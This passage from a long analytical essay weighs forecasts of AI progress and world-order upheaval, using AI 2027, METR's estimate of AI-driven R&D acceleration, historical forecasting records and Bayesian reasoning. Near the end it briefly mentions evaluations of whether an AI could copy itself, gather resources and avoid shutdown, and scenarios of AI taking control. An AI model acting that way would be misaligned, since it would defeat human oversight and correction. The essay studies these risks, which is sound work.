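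Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would not allow anyone such a lead. They expected states to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, at first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They gave no date, and the theory is hard to test because successful sabotage might look like an accident.

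Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published "The Adolescence of Technology" in January 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he argued that powerful AI could be two years away and that autocratic states might use it for repression. By Quartz's count, he referred twelve times to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of systems cleverer than Nobel laureates and working together at machine speed. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another of his essays, compared political institutions to Tolkien's talking trees, which need a whole day to say hello.

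A prediction that something "could be two years away" cannot fail, because it allows for a longer wait. Amodei had also written in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but that it might take much longer.

| Claim | Date | Mechanism | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AGI plausible by 2027 | Automated research gives one country a decisive lead | A government AGI project by 2028 |
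| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superintelligence by the end of 2027, in the scenario | AI improves AI during a race with China | The scenario's own milestones |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | None | Rivals sabotage any bid for dominance | A state attacks a rival's AI project for this reason |
| Amodei, 2026 | Perhaps early 2028 | AI gains power faster than institutions adapt | AI better than people at nearly everything |
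| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Decades | People and organisations adopt AI slowly | Productivity and hours of use |

### The case for slow diffusion

The last row gives the forecast of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, who published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal over decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until about forty years after the first power stations, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want evidence.

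They also think people confuse trying AI with relying on it. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, a figure that made headlines. But most used it so rarely that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Their argument is mostly about AI's effects, so rapid gains on tests do not refute it. They also made at least one forecast about what AI will be able to do, that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at predicting geopolitical events such as elections. They set no deadline, so this forecast can never be conclusively confirmed, though AI could still prove it wrong.

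Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a guide to their essay that it described a worldview more than a set of predictions. They then published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team in the magazine *Asterisk*, in which both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until something like strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be normal. Their disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, and is mainly about whether such a system is coming soon and how much the outside world would slow it down.

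A survey of scientists supports the idea of bottlenecks. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 British and American scientists in 2026 and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that it helped less in the laboratory. If ideas become easier to generate but experiments don't become easier to run, more ideas go untested. About 41% of the scientists had a growing backlog of untested ideas, and about 25% had a shrinking one.

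### The tests that AI passed early

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared them with the forecasts.

Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to the results that AI systems went on to achieve.

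| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a log score of 3.8, while the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84 and 2.5. Both groups did much worse than someone who had said 50%. If the four results were independent, their combined probability would be about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. They were not independent, because the same advances in language models raised several of the AI scores, so the results are closer to one large surprise than four.

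Both groups were too optimistic about some technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend.

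That failure weakens the case for distrusting trend lines, but many of the questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that did not happen, which simple rules predict well. The larger errors about AI came from underestimating how fast it would progress.

One of the questions that resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

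The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) has since recruited a panel of 339 specialists in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who make new forecasts about once a month. In the early results, members on average gave a 23% chance to very rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in weeks, and 28% to slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant. The median forecast was that AI would assist 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. That rise would be quick compared with the spread of electricity, but most working hours would still not involve AI.

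### Grading "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions in *AI 2027*, as few of the forecasters in earlier decades did. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published early in 2026, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

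The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted that the leading company would be earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. OpenAI reached a value of $500 billion that October, four months later than predicted. The leading American companies were within about two months of one another, whereas the scenario's fictional leader was three to nine months ahead.

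Forecasters outside the project made similar mistakes. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI's analysis with two partners, reports that survey respondents predicted a SWE-bench score of 88% at the end of 2025, when it was 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' combined revenues by about half. So 2025 did not fit the simple account in which AI capabilities advance quickly while the economy lags.

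By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also describes a new way of forecasting the "automated coder", defined as AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

The method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The authors assume that uplift minus one, the extra speed, keeps doubling at a fixed interval:

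months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, putting the date around May 2028. If uplift had been only 1.2 in August, the same calculation would give 33 months and a date in 2029. The starting point matters less than one might expect because the calculation assumes exponential growth, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the trend continuing. The estimate of that trend rests partly on Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity.

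People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up work. In 2025 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had sixteen experienced programmers complete 246 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools on each. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and economists expected a cut of 39%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. A later METR study found a speed-up of 4 to 20%, which METR thought was an underestimate because the people who valued AI most were less willing to take part.

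The scenario's forecasts about politics did worse than those about coding. It predicted that the Chinese government would recognize AI's importance in mid-2026 and bring the country's AI projects together. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says this has not happened, as far as its authors can tell. They say their biggest error was their forecast of how prominent AI would be among the public's concerns, although they now doubt the survey question they chose. They were about right that Chinese models would be roughly six months behind the best American ones.

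The authors' own forecasts have moved back and forth.

| When | Progress compared with *AI 2027* | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | About 65% of its pace | Full coding automation in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | No new grade | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | 70–90% of its pace | Even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
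| November 2026 | AI's boost to research is five months ahead | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 (all the authors) |

The April figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the November figures come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Each dated forecast should get its own score, as should each of Gordon Chang's deadlines for China.

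FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-authored the original timeline research, predicted from the start that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as its partners thought, and the disagreement is still unresolved. Six months after publication, the company was still defending a "not-so-fast" thesis, and quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on what was holding back coding agents: "Actually making it work."

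### Forecasts that came too soon

AI forecasters have a much longer record of being too optimistic. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took thirty-nine. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

These quotations are famous because they were wrong, so they have the same selection problem as Mueller's nuclear alarms. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) tried to avoid this problem in *How We're Predicting AI* by collecting 95 predicted dates for human-level AI. More than a third fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whatever decade it was made in, so we can learn little about AI from those dates. Experts' dates were much like everyone else's.

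Surveys of researchers are also sensitive to how questions are worded. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave an even chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey a year before. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording.

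Several forecasts about work failed because forecasters or their readers assumed that advances in what machines could do would quickly affect employment or sales. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what machines might be able to do and said they were not predicting how many jobs would be lost, but many readers took the figure as a forecast of job losses. Ten years later, American unemployment was below 4%.

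Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software has since matched specialists on some kinds of scan, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and hospitals ordered more scans.

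Self-driving cars arrived later and spread more slowly than predicted. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, promised more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service only in 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo, the American leader, had only about 2,500 robotaxis late that year.

Amodei's best-known short-term forecast was also too early. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. That was wrong for the software industry as a whole, but much more accurate inside AI companies, where, he now says, AI writes most of the code. His May 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years has until 2030 to come true.

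| Forecast | What it was about | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Chess (capability) | 1968 | Wrong. It happened in 1997 |
| Simon, 1965 | Any human work (capability) | 1985 | Wrong |
| Hinton, 2016 | No need to train radiologists (jobs) | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Wrong so far, as a judgement |
| Musk, 2019 | A million robotaxis (deployment) | 2020 | Wrong |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold standard (capability) | 2025 | It happened. Brier score 0.95 |
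| Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code (adoption) | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry, as a judgement |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified (capability) | Mid-2025 | Wrong. The best score was 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | $18 billion in yearly revenue (economy) | End of 2025 | Slightly too low |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | China pulls its AI projects together (politics) | Mid-2026 | Has not happened |

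Forecasters have erred in both directions on AI capability. Early pioneers expected far too much progress, participants in the 2022 tournament expected too little, and forecasts for 2025 were sometimes slightly too high. The well-known forecasts about jobs and deployment mostly predicted change too early, while revenue has beaten expectations. Hardly any forecasts about power among states have been resolved. The claim that an AI lead can overturn the world order remains untested, because no one has had the kind of lead that Aschenbrenner described.

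### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Most of the abrupt scenarios depend on AI speeding up AI research, with the better systems that result speeding it up further. Without this feedback, a lead of four to six months over China would stay that size. If only the leader's progress doubled in speed, its lead would grow each month by a month's progress at the old pace.

The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test results, computing power and staff numbers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI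 caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate is highly uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test results are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR was still confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

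Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version of the same report expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but Anthropic had made 2 a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

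By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of Google DeepMind's AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The newspaper describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, so he may have meant the same partial automation that the October report describes.

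METR's and Google's findings are compatible, because AI may be helping one company more than the other, and because it can speed up coding far more than research as a whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–25, but that AI can't yet design and build its own successor without people. If a team ships eight times as much code but improves its models only twice as fast, something other than code must be limiting its progress.

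Lifland, Halstead and colleagues nevertheless made their large revision in November mainly because of METR's report. They took it to show that AI alone had caused a speed-up of 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. If the 1.7 figure is right, they underestimated progress much as the superforecasters did with the Olympiad, even though they were known for expecting fast progress. But if the overall speed-up is the 1.4 times that METR found with all companies included, and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up due to AI alone is only about 1.3 times.

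They now give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will exist before 2028. Their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 has a close deadline but will be hard to check. It comes true when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI, and no company has to make that choice. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, which the forecasters are urging companies and governments to do. Amodei also called for a slowdown in September. If one happens, a failed forecast could be excused because its assumption wasn't met, as Herman Kahn's warnings of nuclear war could be.

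## How much should the past record count when weighing claims about AI?

Predictions that the world order will abruptly break down have usually failed, and people who expect AI to cause such a breakdown are making a prediction of this kind. The nuclear explosions C. P. Snow predicted did not happen, and China's Communist Party stayed in power past both of the dates Gordon Chang gave for its collapse. Someone who knew nothing about AI, except that clever people were predicting an upheaval, might reasonably expect this prediction to fail too. That is an argument from the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases turned out and setting aside its details. Taking the inside view means forecasting from those details, such as how fast AI is improving and what a government could do with it.

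One argument against judging claims about AI by past geopolitical alarms is that AI has more in common with farming or the steam engine than with Greece's membership of the euro. Another is that the record also includes large errors in the opposite direction, so a person who dismissed every alarm would have been right in most years but wrong about some of the most important events. Most specialists failed to predict the end of the Soviet Union, and superforecasters thought AI had almost no chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

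### Reference class tennis

Writers on the discussion site LessWrong and its predecessor argued about this long before today's AI systems existed. A commenter called taw grouped the idea of self-improving AI with all past beliefs in the coming of a new world, claimed that none of them had come true, and wanted to dismiss it for that reason. The economist Robin Hanson also favoured the outside view, which judges a case by the record of similar cases, but he compared AI with the few occasions when growth sped up permanently. Yudkowsky sets out Hanson's figures in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*.

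| What was growing | From | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years |
| The industrial economy | About 1730 | 58 years at first, now about 15 |

Hanson extrapolated that the economy would double every week or two in the next phase. On these figures, each phase grew about 60 to 270 times as fast as the one before, which would instead give a doubling time of three to fourteen weeks. Either would be a greater upheaval than anything in *AI 2027* short of extinction, so taking the outside view does not always lead to calm forecasts. It is much less useful for predicting when the next phase will begin. Two changes of phase in the 6,700 years since 4700 BC imply a 0.3% chance of another in any decade if the rate is constant, but that is probably too low because the phases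 have been getting shorter.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected self-improving AI to arrive much more abruptly than Hanson did, called this kind of argument "reference class tennis". He suspected that people usually pick the reference class after they have picked the answer. If he had to pick one, he would compare AI with the origin of life and the origin of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on as before will look "pathetically overconservative".

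He thinks the outside view works when there are many similar cases. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days early finished one day before the deadline, as they said they had on earlier assignments. Predicting the next essay from the last few is like drawing another ball from the same barrel. He doesn't think this applies to four changes in the speed of growth, which came at intervals ranging from a few thousand years to hundreds of millions.

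Hanson replied in the comments that the difference is one of degree. He said every forecast relies on abstractions, and asked how well "intelligence" and "self-improving" had served earlier forecasters. His debate with Yudkowsky, later collected as a book, had begun in November 2008 with Hanson observing that people have long used tools to improve other tools, and that these cycles contribute to growth. If so, AI that improves AI is partly an old phenomenon, and past growth is relevant to it.

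Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and make vague predictions, such as that some AI would eventually improve itself very quickly. A reader of *The Weak Inside View* objected that predictions nobody can refute are like unfalsifiable science. The reply was that someone who doesn't know when AI will start improving itself shouldn't pretend to. That is honest, but predictions this vague can't be scored, which is a serious weakness of his method. The dated forecasts the *AI 2027* team now publishes are much more useful, even when they are wrong.

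Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads that team, has complained that people now use "outside view" for so many kinds of reasoning that weak arguments benefit from the good reputation of proper reference-class forecasting (*Taboo “Outside View”*). A comment on *Outside View as the Main Debiasing Technique* adds that we need some inside view even to decide which reference class a case belongs to. Whether AI belongs with the steam engine or with Chang's forecasts about China depends on what AI can do, so deciding requires studying AI.

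In 2005 a member of the Extropy mailing list, a forum for futurists, suggested a reference class that would avoid some of this. Researchers could collect every prediction of an event that the forecaster called unprecedented, then count how many came true and how long they took (*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*). Someone replied that "if the reference class isn't immediately obvious, you can't make one up". The count would still be useful, because people often claim that "this time is different". But it would need to include successful predictions, such as the atomic bombs H. G. Wells imagined in a 1914 novel.

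### How often does technology jump?

Researchers at AI Impacts have attempted such a count for technology, looking for sudden jumps in 37 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each clearly advanced some measure by more than a century's progress at the previous rate. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first intercontinental missile.

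About 32% of the trends had at least one such jump. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this is at best an upper limit for technology in general. The average trend had 0.001 large jumps a year, or about a 1% chance per decade. AI has many trends, though, and a jump in any of them could attract attention.

A large jump in one feature of a product often brings a much smaller gain in its usefulness. The sixteen trends that tracked product features averaged 4.6 breaks each, counting small and doubtful ones, while the other trends averaged 0.7. The three that tracked value after costs had none, though value after costs is also the hardest to measure. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph, which failed within weeks, carried short messages much faster than ships did. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything over about 1,400 words.

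Nuclear weapons show the same difference. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. Yet Grace found no clear evidence that early nuclear weapons were cheaper for the same explosive power. Similarly, an AI that suddenly does far better on a test could be too expensive or unreliable to give a state much power.

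The AI trends in the study were smooth. Chess programs improved so steadily that a four-year lead over the trend in 2008 stood out. AlexNet, a celebrated image-recognition system, was only a few years ahead of its trend.

But smooth progress can have abrupt effects when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes got steadily faster and flew further after 1903, yet for sixteen years this made no difference to the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far without stopping. The first to do it, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. If AI needs to reach a certain level before it can do research without people, its effects could arrive just as suddenly. Anyone who followed the trends in speed and range could have predicted the transatlantic flight, which is a good reason to track AI's progress towards particular thresholds.

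### When would the Soviet Union get the bomb?

From 1945, American officials and scientists tried to predict how long the US monopoly on nuclear weapons would last. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts. Their task was easier than predicting AI, because they had only one rival to consider and already knew how to build a bomb. The monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

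| Forecaster | When | First Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps six years | 2 years too late |
| Leslie Groves, wartime head of the American bomb project | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, US senator | December 1945 | Perhaps two years | Nearly 2 years too early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | About 2 years too late |
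| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | At least four years | Nearly 3 years too late, or more |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | 4 years too late |

Groves knew more secrets than anyone else in the table and made the worst forecast. One secret was that he controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, but he did not know that uranium was fairly plentiful, because hardly anyone had looked for it before the war. He thought the ruined Soviet economy could not build a nuclear industry, and underestimated how far Stalin would go to make it build one. He also seems to have ignored Soviet spying on his own project, though he knew more about that spying than the other forecasters did.

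The physicists did better partly by luck. Gordin points out that the obstacles Groves had named, such as scarce uranium and damaged industry, were the ones that slowed the Soviet project most. The physicists had paid less attention to them.

Many forecasters agreed on "five years" for the Soviet atomic program, but they meant different things. Some were predicting a first test, while others may have meant a working reactor, a stockpile, or bombers that could reach America. People who said five years in 1945 were still saying it in 1947. The predicted arrival of human-level AI has often stayed about two decades away in the same way.

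Most of these forecasters expected their country's lead to last longer than it did. The argument that an American lead in AI will be safe for years because rivals lack chips or talent is much like Groves's. It could be right this time, but secrecy again makes it hard to check.

### What did four years of monopoly achieve?

The American nuclear monopoly lasted just over four years, at least twice as long as the lead in superintelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks could be decisive. During those years Stalin imposed communist governments on much of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The new order of two superpowers came mainly from the defeat of Germany and from where the armies stood at the end of the war. Nuclear weapons then changed relations between the superpowers gradually. The Soviet Union did not test a missile that could reach America until August 1957. Such missiles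 cut a weapon's travel time from Moscow to New York from about fourteen hours to 24 minutes.

Even the atomic bomb, one of the largest jumps in the history of technology, did not by itself cause the world order to collapse. The comparison with AI has limits, because the United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and its leaders chose not to threaten Moscow with a preventive war. A company or government with superintelligence could copy it cheaply and use it for almost anything, and might be less restrained. The bomb is also only one case, but it suggests that anyone who predicts a decisive AI lead should explain how the leader would use it to gain control over other states before they caught up.

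### How much does an alarm tell us?

Bayes' rule can show how much an alarm should change our minds. We can start from the 15% chance per decade that comes from counting six changes of world order since 1648. Suppose that prominent people sound the alarm in 80% of decades before a reordering and in 60% of other decades. These percentages are invented, because nobody has counted. The rule is simplest with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

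new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if a reordering is coming ÷ chance of it if not)

A 15% chance is odds of 0.15/0.85, or 0.176. An alarm multiplies this by 0.8/0.6, giving 0.235, or a 19% chance. The alarm adds only four percentage points because people sound it so often even when nothing follows. On the same assumptions, a decade without alarms would be more informative, lowering the chance from 15% to 8%.

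Evidence that is five times as likely if a reordering is coming has a much larger effect.

| Starting chance per decade | After an alarm | After evidence five times likelier before a reordering |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (changes without a great-power war) | 3.4% | 12% |
| 15% (all six changes) | 19% | 47% |
| 24% (changes since 1914) | 30% | 61% |

The choice of base rate matters about as much as the evidence. A sceptic who starts from 2.6% and a worrier who starts from 24% could both reason correctly from the same strong evidence and end up at 12% and 61%.

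High benchmark scores are probably not evidence of that strength. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had predicted the 2025 scores about as well as people who expected it later, so the scores did little to show which group was right. A warning from the head of an AI company is weak evidence too, since such warnings are common.

If a leading developer's advantage over its rivals grew from months to years, that would be much better evidence. If we thought this had a 50% chance of happening before a reordering and a 10% chance otherwise, seeing it would raise our estimate from 15% to 47%, and not seeing it by the end of the decade would lower the estimate to 9%. Governments attacking one another's data centres would also count as evidence. So would an AI system that could reliably find submarines carrying nuclear missiles, because it would weaken the deterrence that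 great powers rely on. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is relevant, but it is better evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive than about whether one state will gain control over others.

We also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If an alarm and a piece of strong evidence were independent, together they would raise the chance from 15% to 54%. But people often sound the alarm because they have seen the evidence, and then the alarm adds little or nothing.

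### Separating capability from consequences

The 15% covers a change of order from any cause. A claim about AI combines the chance that AI becomes extremely capable with the chance that the order changes abruptly if it does. If the ordinary 15% applies in a world without such AI, then

total chance = P(capable AI) × P(order change if capable AI) + P(no capable AI) × 15%

The next table applies this formula to some assumed values for the coming decade.

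| Chance of extremely capable AI | If such AI makes the chance of an order change 15% | If 30% | If 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 19% | 26% |
| 50% | 15% | 23% | 38% |
| 90% | 15% | 29% | 56% |

When capable AI arrives matters to this calculation only if it makes a change in world order more likely than usual. People who argue only about dates for AGI therefore leave out the question of whether it would have that effect.

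The failed forecasts of nuclear war and Chinese collapse are almost no help in predicting when AI will reach a given level. The record of AI forecasting is more relevant, though it includes predictions that were too early and others that were too late. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that in 2022 the median superforecaster expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, ten years later than it did. Measured trends deserve more weight in judging AI timelines than a general distrust of alarming predictions.

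The history of states is a better guide to what happens after the capability arrives. Rivals have caught up sooner than expected, alliances have outlasted their purpose, and relative power has usually shifted over decades. But people made the decisions and did the research throughout that history, so it should count for less if AI takes over both.

### What changed people's minds?

The study by Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether long argument brings the two sides closer to agreement. In April and May 2023 they recruited eleven people who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and eleven who were concerned about that risk. They defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which is far worse than a collapse of world order. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Most of the concerned group worked on AI safety or knew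 the subject well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing on video calls, and the median concerned participant spent 31. According to Tetlock's *Vita*, most of the same researchers published a journal article on this work, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
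| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. One had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived, and another had come to think that AI might take control without killing everyone. The sixth gave no reason. The sceptics hardly moved as a group. Five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error, and their median rose slightly while their mean fell.

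Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement. Both sides also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The two sides disagreed almost entirely about the consequences of such AI. If a catastrophe requires it, dividing the medians gives a crude estimate of the chance of one if that AI arrives, about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group.

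The two groups also used different reference classes. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans reached their continents. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

Participants then looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The expected change is small partly because a person's present forecast should equal the average of the forecasts she expects to hold later. Someone at 0.1% can therefore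 give herself at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%.

Twenty-two people are too few to represent sceptics and worriers in general, and the researchers had chosen them because they disagreed. People are also often stubborn in arguments about subjects other than AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on joint studies, and only about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed.

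Estimates of AI risk can depend more on who is asked and how the question is worded than on any argument. After a March 2026 talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 89 attendees gave a median estimate of 70% for the chance of extinction or severe loss of human control, assuming that nobody held AI development back (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). People who choose to attend such a talk are not a random sample. On a milder question, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) found that experts and superforecasters now agree that a major harmful event caused by AI is more likely than not by 2050.

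### Acting on a small chance

Several of the sceptics still wanted governments to act. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them said. A precaution is worth its price if

chance of the disaster × loss × share of the risk removed > cost of the precaution

Suppose that a collapse of the world order would cost one year of world output, about $126 trillion, and that a policy would halve a 1% risk of it over a decade. The expected benefit is 0.01 × $126 trillion × 0.5, or $630 billion. A $50 billion programme of testing and monitoring that achieved this would cost far less than its expected benefit. If governments paid for it in each of a hundred decades with the same 1% risk, about 99 of the alarms would be false. They would have spent $5 trillion to avoid, on average, half a collapse, or $63 trillion in losses.

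The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that we cannot be sure superintelligence is more than a decade away, and should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. A critic replied, in the comments on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, that superintelligence has only a very small chance of arriving in any given decade. That would be a sensible starting point for someone with no information about AI, but it is a poor guide now that forecasters can measure how fast AI systems are improving.

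The same reasoning can go too far. Another sceptic in the 2023 study said that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. That is true of measures that sacrifice little, but a permanent ban on advanced AI would sacrifice a great deal and is much easier to justify at 25%. If any probability above zero justified action, governments would have had to act on Igor Panarin's forecast that America would break into six parts.

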